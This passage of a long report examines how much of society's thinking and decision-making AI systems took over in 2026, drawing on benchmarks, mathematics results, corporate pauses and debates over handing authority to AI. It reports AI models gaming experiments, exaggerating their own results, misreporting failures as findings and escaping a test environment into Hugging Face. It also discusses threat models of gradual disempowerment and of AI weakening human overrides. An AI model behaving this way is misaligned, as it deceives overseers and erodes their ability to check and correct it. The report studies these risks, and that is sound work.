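Most of the figures come from companies that sell the systems they measure. OpenAI employees wrote the Codex study with two academics whom the company paid as contractors. The Next Web objected that no independent party had verified the figures and that the study did not address whether OpenAI encouraged its staff to use Codex. The study does mention an internal effort to spread Codex, including training sessions, which makes the high usage less surprising. OpenAI later repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*,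 a post for business customers. Anthropic published its figures as it prepared to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion according to Fortune (2026).

Employees can have reasons to raise their recorded AI use. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reported that Google had tied AI use to some performance reviews. Some teams at Meta had a target for the first half of 2026 that 65 per cent of engineers would write more than three quarters of their code with AI. Under such a target, an engineer may use an agent even where it doesn't help. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code.

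Chan and colleagues point out that companies might also understate how advanced their automation is, for fear of government intervention. OpenAI has an interest in telling customers that its agents are powerful and in telling governments that people are still in charge, so neither statement is strong evidence by itself. Its admission that more than half of the longer successful tasks needed human help is more credible because it makes the product look worse. Anthropic's comment that the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity is more credible for the same reason.

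Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data in a standard way. Such data could greatly improve Kwa's estimate, where the largest uncertainties are how wordy Claude's code is, how much of it is useful and how Anthropic's researchers divide their time. Anthropic could investigate all three with its own records.

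## Tests of research judgement and results in mathematics

Controlled tests can show how well AI would make the decisions that a company's researchers still make themselves, which the company's records cannot. The tests give such decisions to an AI model and compare the outcome with what people achieved. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results appear at first to conflict.

### Choosing the next experiment

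*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks sets a fixed problem in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent (always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The model can use 40 hours of chip time over at most five days.

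Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had the same coding agent and limits but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. Since everyone used the same coding agent, differences in the results should mostly reflect the choice of experiments.

The main measure is a "compute multiplier". If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, which corresponds to matching the expert's final result in about 17 hours. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied a lot between tasks. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

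Final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The two trends are compatible because extra chip time usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose doubling the chip time improves a result by 5 per cent. A model whose results are 5 per cent better than the expert's at every stage then needs only half the chip time to match the expert, so it has a multiplier of 2. A model can therefore have a high multiplier even if its results are only slightly better.

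The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs of each model but took only the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's, so a laboratory could buy 32 machine attempts for the price of one human attempt and keep the best. The strongest experts, however, were better at telling whether an improvement was real. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller gain, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

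Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20 per cent followed an existing recipe, 72 per cent combined published components and 8 per cent modified a published component. The test therefore shows that AI can search among known ideas at least as efficiently as good researchers, but it does not show whether either could have invented something new.

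### Matching a known invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test that did require invention. Human researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had not been exposed to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Without internet access, each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop its own training technique.

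On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15 per cent after correcting for the fact that Sol's method slowed training and excluding gains that broke the terms of the task. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models played this down and exaggerated how new their methods were, so people had to check everything.

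The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, which made the task easier for them. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. The technique was therefore hard to make work as well as to think of.

This is one invention, and Epoch AI picked it because it had succeeded. Nobody knows how often a human team with 3,000 hours of chip time would produce something as good, because teams that fail rarely publish. The models fell far short of a notable human success, which is a much higher standard than the typical result of a month of human research.

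### Questions without a score

In both of those tests the models had a specific number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a test without such a target. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

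The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault without help, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and then presented the weak negative findings as substantial. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

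More money would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. An AI reviewer that they could consult never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

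Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already spent months answering the questions in their own way, while the agents had six days. These are good reasons not to generalise about how often agents fail, but they do not make it likely that the two papers were good.

In a smaller test of how well models choose research directions, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Agreement is an imperfect standard because the researchers may have preferred the wrong proposals, and a model with better judgement than theirs would be marked down for disagreeing.

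Epoch AI's tests on its own office work mix clear tasks with open-ended ones. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the group had given six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain the scoring: the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Astra made a revealing mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on output so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The newer models in the November round failed too, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

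### Why the tests disagree

The age of the models explains little of the conflict. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, not far below the best experts. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7 in the same test but failed Epoch AI's office tasks.

Having a clear score explains more of the models' success. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how they would be scored, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and it exaggerates the models' disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1, roughly level with the experts. Kirgis and colleagues went further by letting the agents decide what would count as an answer, and the agents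 did worst at that decision.

Some tests report success as a multiplier, which can rise smoothly from 0.5 to 2, while others report only a pass or a fail, so a paper that improves from terrible to mediocre is rejected both times. A pass mark helps show how work is divided, because a person who has to find and repair the faulty third of a report is still doing much of the thinking. However, progress below the pass mark doesn't show in the results. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score could stay at 65 per cent while AI takes over more of the group's work.

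None of these results measures the AI share, since a laboratory might have a model with excellent research judgement and never let it choose an experiment. But researchers can test a model within weeks of its release, before organisations have decided what work to hand over to it, so a sustained run of passes on open-ended questions would be an early warning of a crossing in AI research. As of late 2026, models have passed only on problems that someone else had already defined.

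### Counting solved problems

An unusually large share of mathematics consists of problems that someone else has already defined. An open conjecture is a precise statement, and an attempted proof either establishes it or does not. Mathematicians also keep lists of such problems, so it is possible to count results instead of testing abilities.

The broadest count is *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder on the forum LessWrong. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

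At their record pace of four a year, people without AI would have resolved two of the top 100 in six months, leaving roughly 30 of the 32, or 94 per cent, for AI. Even if they had worked five times as fast, AI would have accounted for about 22, or 69 per cent. The crossing has therefore very probably happened for famous open problems.

Any such estimate has to classify results as human or AI, but many come from both. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) quotes the mathematician Abhishek Saha, who spent a day using a model on routine work that would once have taken weeks and felt like a "conductor" instead of the whole orchestra. A theorem produced this way could be classified as either.

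OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is much easier to classify, because hardly any human thinking went into the proofs while the model was producing them. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results, and withdrew three of them soon afterwards. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt that included an instruction to resolve the problem fully even if it was open. Each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. By one ranking that Zvi cites, the results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

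The success rate was about 9 per cent (372 of 4,000). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish which problems the model failed to solve. The distribution of these roughly 3,600 failures matters for forecasting. If they were spread evenly over mathematics, a few more attempts or a slightly better model might solve many of them, but if they were concentrated in areas that need new concepts, AI's lead could fail to extend to those areas.

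The count also depends on a limited stock of problems. With 32 of the top 100 solved in six months, the other 68 would last about 13 months at the same pace, and the number of new solutions would then collapse even if AI were no weaker. A long-term measure would need a steady supply of new problems, and that supply may be shrinking. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures because they fear bots will collect them.

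### Whose problems and whose theory

People had posed the problems, often decades earlier. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts how Thomas Bloom, who collected them on a website, worked out the most sensible version of each. The site marked 111 problems as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those solutions were years old and had previously gone unnoticed. A tally of solved problems can therefore partly measure how well people search the literature.

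People also decided which problems the machines would attempt, and not only for mathematical reasons. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI used its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The company spent millions of dollars on computing for the effort. Many mathematicians objected to this way of setting priorities. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

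So humans still did the thinking that determined what got researched in this case, which is the first item in KMO's definition. That thinking was brief compared with the thinking that went into the proofs, so it barely counts on the volume reading, but it counts for a lot on the difference reading because there would have been no results without a choice of problems.

Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), a committee of outside experts including Douglas and Gross accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it builds on.

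The complaint is about fairness, and even if it is entirely justified, it does not change the date of the crossing. The AI share covers one year at a time, so theory that people developed in earlier decades counts toward the human total for those decades, just as a physicist's work today does not count as Newton's. Counting that theory toward the human total for 2026 would make a crossing almost impossible in any field with a long history, since even a fully automated field would still use human ideas.

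After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished research. OpenAI denies this. If he were right, some of the thinking behind the proof would be human work from the same period, and AI's share of the result would be lower.

Ideas have also passed from AI to human researchers. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, and within a week human researchers had adapted the disproof's central technique to settle another well-known conjecture. Counting solved problems would give AI and humans one each, even though the human result depended on the AI's.

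### From famous problems to the whole field

Besides solving famous problems, mathematicians prove thousands of lesser theorems, invent definitions, find new questions and explain results to each other. In *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, an article reposted by kolaking (2026), the mathematician Trefor Bazett noted that people still produced most new results in any given month. He wrote this in the summer, before OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, but that release would not by itself reverse a monthly majority.

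Whether mathematics as a whole has crossed depends on how much weight the famous problems get. Suppose that AI does 94 per cent of the work on them and 10 per cent of the work on everything else (the second figure is invented). If the famous problems carry 10 per cent of the weight, AI's share of mathematics is 18 per cent. Its share reaches 50 per cent only if they carry about 48 per cent of the weight.

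There are arguments for a large weight and for a small one. Mathematicians mention these problems often because a solution would affect a lot of other work, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) uses mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems into tiers of significance for much the same reason. But part of a problem's value is what people discover while failing to solve it. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of *Quanta*, argues that mathematicians pose problems because the problems are interesting journeys, and that AI models "just skip to the end". Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, similarly warned in an open letter that AI companies were closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. The unit distance proof is a counterexample to the strongest version of this worry, since it contained a technique that people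 quickly reused.

The effects outside mathematics are even smaller for now. Zvi suggested that a faster method for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the world's computing, might be the most useful of the October results. Nobody had yet found a case where it was faster in practice.

### From one field to a civilisation

Pure mathematics is a tiny part of all consequential cognitive work. If it made up a thousandth of the total, AI doing all of it would raise AI's overall share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A crossing in mathematics therefore matters mainly as a precedent.

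The precedent of mathematics supports the claim that AI can quickly take over from humans in a field. In the spring of 2026 a single AI disproof in geometry was a sensation, and by December AI had probably produced most of the year's solutions to famous problems. The logistic curve predicts this kind of steep rise. The change was visible almost at once because mathematicians had agreed on the list of problems beforehand.

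The precedent is weaker evidence about fields where failure is harmful or hard to detect. OpenAI's model could fail on nine problems out of ten and waste little more than computing time, because a failed proof harms nobody and checking can expose it. A finance ministry cannot try ten budgets on the same country and keep the one that works. It also has to decide what the budget is for, which is more like the questions Kirgis and colleagues set than like a conjecture. A modest but reliable AI lead in that kind of work would be better evidence for a claim about civilisation than solving all 68 remaining problems.

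## Doing the thinking and making the decisions

An AI system could understand the purpose of a budget better than any finance ministry does and still have no power to set one. The amount of thinking someone does is separate from their authority over the outcome, as large companies show. In a firm whose 10,000 employees each work 2,000 hours a year, a chief executive who works 3,000 hours contributes about 0.015 per cent of the total hours, yet can close a division that thousands of colleagues spent years building. If AI systems took over all the other jobs, they would do nearly all of the firm's thinking, but the chief executive might have as much control over the firm as before.

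An AI can also make the decisions while doing little of the thinking. Suppose a national research agency lets an AI system decide each January how to split the budget among 20 fields, and 50,000 human scientists then spend the year on the work it has funded. The AI does almost none of the year's thinking, but it has directed all of it. Measured by the volume of thinking, the country is far from the crossing, although its research policy already resembles that of an AI-directed civilisation.

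### Ten thousand proposals

Many decisions fall between these extremes, with an AI system preparing a choice that a person then makes. As an invented illustration, a foundation receives 10,000 research proposals, an AI cuts them to 50, and the foundation's director picks five. One way to compare the two contributions is by how far each narrowed the field, measured in bits, where one bit is a halving:

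bits = log₂ (number before / number after).

The AI narrowed 10,000 options to 50, which supplied log₂ (10,000 / 50), or 7.6 bits. The director narrowed those 50 to 5, which supplied log₂ (50 / 5), or 3.3 bits. By this measure the AI made 70 per cent of the decision.

Another reasonable measure counts the possible selections. The AI chose one of about 2⁴⁵⁰ possible sets of 50, and the director chose one of about 2²¹ possible sets of five, so the AI's share of the bits is 96 per cent. Neither measure reflects how much the narrowing mattered. If 9,900 of the proposals were duplicates or nonsense that any clerk would have rejected, 6.6 of the AI's 7.6 bits were clerical work, and only the last bit, from narrowing 100 proposals to 50, was real selection. The director's 3.3 bits likewise mean little if the remaining 50 proposals are so alike that it hardly matters which five are chosen.

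The bit count also omits who set the criteria. If the director specified that proposals must concern malaria, cost under $200,000 and share their data, and the AI only applied those rules, the director could replace the whole shortlist by changing one line. But if the director asked for "the most promising" proposals, the AI had to decide what "promising" meant. It could have determined the director's choice by listing five strong proposals with 45 weak ones, and the director's selection would still count as 3.3 bits.

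Authority therefore depends largely on who can change the criteria. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes effective human agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A director who leaves the shortlist to an AI for ten years but can still change the criteria has only delegated the work. The director's control becomes nominal, and vetoes become symbolic, as KMO puts it, when changing the criteria on paper no longer affects which proposals win.

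### How authority could pass without a seizure

Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could reach this condition through many small steps, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote, complain and shop elsewhere, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each of these roles, institutions will need people less and be under less pressure to look after human interests.

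In the economy, AI would first replace human labour and then take over business decisions. In culture, AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and so influence what people want. A state that drew its revenue from automated companies and ran its offices with AI could ignore its citizens and still function. These changes would reinforce each other, since economic power brings political influence and cultural change alters voters' views. Kulveit et al. think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, even if no AI had seized power and each step had seemed sensible to the people who took it.

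The British monarchy shows where such a process might end. Parliament still needs the monarch's assent to make a law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The example is less useful for showing how authority passes, because the Crown lost much of its power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

One objection is that the convincing versions of the argument require either misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what its owners want, or a small group of humans using AI to take power. Otherwise, the people in charge could notice the drift and tell their systems to stop. Defenders reply that an AI may serve an institution faithfully without serving any particular person. A tax authority's system would pursue the authority's interests, and the official nominally in charge may have little say in what those are. Competition can also stop people from acting on what they notice,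 since a company that keeps humans in every decision may lose its customers to one that does not. This reply is good for companies but weaker for states, because a legislature can bind all the companies in a country at once.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that humans could lose effective influence even without competition or a misaligned goal. Human overrides would still interfere with the plans of a single AI that sincerely aims to promote human welfare. If the AI's goal gives little weight to people's power to overrule it, the AI could rationally weaken that power while leaving their formal authority in place.

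The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether a transfer of authority would be bad, since human leaders can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might manage hard problems so much better that people had more effective control over their situation. The post also argues that society can deal with problems as they appear, because a gradual process leaves time to study it and people could use AI to help. This is more reassuring about the early stages than the late ones, when the people who notice a problem may no longer be able to act on it.

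In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism, that such scenarios treat society as passive. Every reaction in them makes the danger worse, and nobody mounts serious opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin a healthy one by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause a political rupture, which he calls a "social singularity", before any technological singularity.

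Signs of such a reaction appeared in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a growing public and political backlash against AI and quoted Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, as saying that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Jedlička's argument is a reason to think a smooth slide less likely, but resistance can fail or come too late.

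### The point of no return

In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used "point of no return" for the date after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI. He argued that it could come well before any AI was visibly in charge. In one of his examples, AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down. In another, AI-driven persuasion damages public debate so badly that nobody can get governments to take the risks seriously. Humans still hold every office in both examples, so checking who signs the laws would not reveal that the point had passed.

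Kokotajlo allowed that influence might fade over several years instead of vanishing on one day. The idea of a point of no return also has a logical difficulty, because whether it has passed depends on the means of intervening. An employee of an AI company might lose the ability to change the company's course years before the national legislature did, and the legislature might lose it before a group of governments acting together.

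None of these dates has to coincide with the crossing. The point of no return could come when AI does 5 per cent of consequential cognitive work, if people have already made commitments that they cannot practically undo. It might never come, even at 95 per cent, if people keep a working way to change the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a strict standard for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets that standard.

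### Signs of nominal control

It is hard to test whether people could regain control unless they try, but when their control is only nominal, ordinary records contain signs of it. In a hypothetical benefits office, for example, an official approves or refuses an AI system's recommendations.

The official refuses one recommendation in 1,000. This proves little by itself, because the recommendations may be excellent. But if an audit finds that 2 per cent of them are wrong, the official is stopping at most one error in 20. The office could learn this sooner by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the official catches.

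The time spent per decision also helps show how much of the thinking an official does. An official who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, the official can read only 24 of them, or 6 per cent, and must approve the rest largely on trust.

Returning to human decisions may also have become too disruptive. If the office has dismissed everyone who knew how to decide cases by hand, switching off the system would stop payments for months, so a manager with full legal power to switch it off would hardly ever do so.

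The most informative sign is what happens after an official refuses an AI's recommendation. If the AI resubmits it the next day with a new justification and the official approves it, the refusal only delayed the outcome by a day. OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model in August 2026 had a similar weakness, because researchers moved much of the work to other models.

Some people hand decisions to AI without being pressed to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer website for Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send them with little or no change. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude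 had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, and the share of rated conversations with such a risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why it rose, though the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed.

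These users could ignore Claude without penalty, so their behaviour suggests that people can give up control in practice even without pressure from competition or a queue of cases. It is weak evidence about officials, who have legal duties and supervisors but also less time. Accepting advice also doesn't necessarily mean losing control. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS; that person still chooses the destination.

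### Two pauses

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies showed that they could still restrain their own systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since run its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

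Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

Both decisions are evidence that human control was not purely nominal, since people ordered a stop and the training stopped or did not start. But Anthropic's managers had little control over the pace of the field. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the company's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay.

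The pauses also tested control where it was easiest to exercise. Hospitals and banks do not depend on a model still in training, so when training stops, the developer loses time and money but nobody else's work is interrupted. Withdrawing a system that thousands of organisations use every day would be a harder test. Because a few executives made both decisions, the pauses show human control but not public control.

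### The dispute over handing over decisions

Before Amodei announced the delay, people were publicly arguing about how much authority humans should give up. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged his audience to reject this consensus, and said that people in the industry shared it because the outcome seemed inevitable to them, whether or not they thought it good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

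A week later, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the data show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

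Leaders of rival companies had publicly taken the opposite position, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all human "agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

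Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces the longer text, in which he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised better and faster decisions. He writes that even if the promise were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination.

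He distinguished government by AI from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He had mixed views on automation and did not expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

Despite their quarrel, all three executives rejected government by AI, and all three ran companies that were building systems to take over more work. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that every Claude model helps it build the next one faster, The Straits Times noted.

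Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is close to the one between authority and the quantity of thinking. It works well for a single task, such as driving a car to an address a passenger has chosen. It becomes less clear as tasks get larger, because an AI that designs a cancer drug from beginning to end may also choose which patients the drug will help and which side effects are acceptable. An organisation could delegate thousands of such tasks, each for good reasons, without ever deciding to let AI set its priorities.

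*Being Against Handoverism* criticises the companies for having no workable plan to avoid this. It argues that every alternative to letting AI take charge is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent systems at all. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, proposes using AI to monitor and control other AI so that people stay in charge. The post says that even his approach would work only if something limited how fast AI improved, and that Barak has no good way to impose such a limit.

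## What AI leaders, researchers and critics say

Sam Altman said in July 2026 that the Singularity was already here, and in November he argued that people must stay in charge. Other leaders of AI companies made similar announcements that year, but they meant several different things by the word, and Elon Musk used it differently from one month to the next.

### From Musk in January to Clark in October

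Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said "We're in the singularity" in early January on the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*. According to LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, he meant an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. But at the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month, he put that moment in the future, saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031.

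On 31 January, Musk wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other. Ma (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. In March, according to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026), Musk explained the word differently, saying it fits because nobody can easily predict what comes next. He added that recursive self-improvement had been going on for some time, with people less and less involved, and that it might be fully automatic by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

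Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The metaphor places the Singularity ahead but doesn't indicate how far.

Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast of 25 July, according to the University of Sydney. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts the unmistakable break that Kurzweil expects with the "gentle" singularity that Altman described in a 2025 essay, a gradual change in which one new ability after another becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that each new ability could then count as another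 sign that the change has arrived, which makes Altman's claim very hard to refute. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Altman had come closer to KMO's crossing in February, at a summit in New Delhi. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes his forecast that by the end of 2028, "more of the world's intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them. Capacity doesn't measure work done, since chips can stand idle, but the forecast shows how far his July statement was from claiming a majority for AI. If AI passes one half at the end of 2028 and grows 4.6-fold a year against 4 per cent for humans, its share in late July 2026 was about 2.6 per cent.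 At 25-fold growth it was about 0.04 per cent. Altman's evidence also concerned ability rather than amount. Outlook Business reports that he cited AI's progress within a year from struggling with school mathematics to doing research.

In his October lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, Jack Clark of Anthropic made the most detailed case that the singularity is under way. He defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he believes 2026 brought convincing evidence that this "has now begun". Clark quotes Vinge in support, but his own definition omits Vinge's condition that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress.

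Clark's evidence includes AI contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, trials of drugs that AI largely designed, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also observes that for half a century most countries have hired more researchers while output per researcher has fallen. A good test of his claim would therefore be whether output per researcher has started to rise across science as a whole. His examples are not enough to settle this, and he places the general speed-up "in the coming years". He also does not mean that AI already builds its own successors unaided. According to Wisdom of Crowds, when he was asked earlier in the year when recursive self-improvement might arrive, he would name 2028 if pressed.

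Not every AI executive uses the word. Clark's colleague Dario Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", Axios reported in August.

### Marcus, Huang and the bottlenecks

The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk that summer in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the chief executives has defined the term, then tries several definitions. He argues that Good's ultraintelligent machine does not exist, since AI can do at most two of ten expert-level tasks he had once listed for a bet. He also says that people have not merged with computers, as Kurzweil expects them to, and can still switch AI off. Companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI, he adds, are quietly hiring again.

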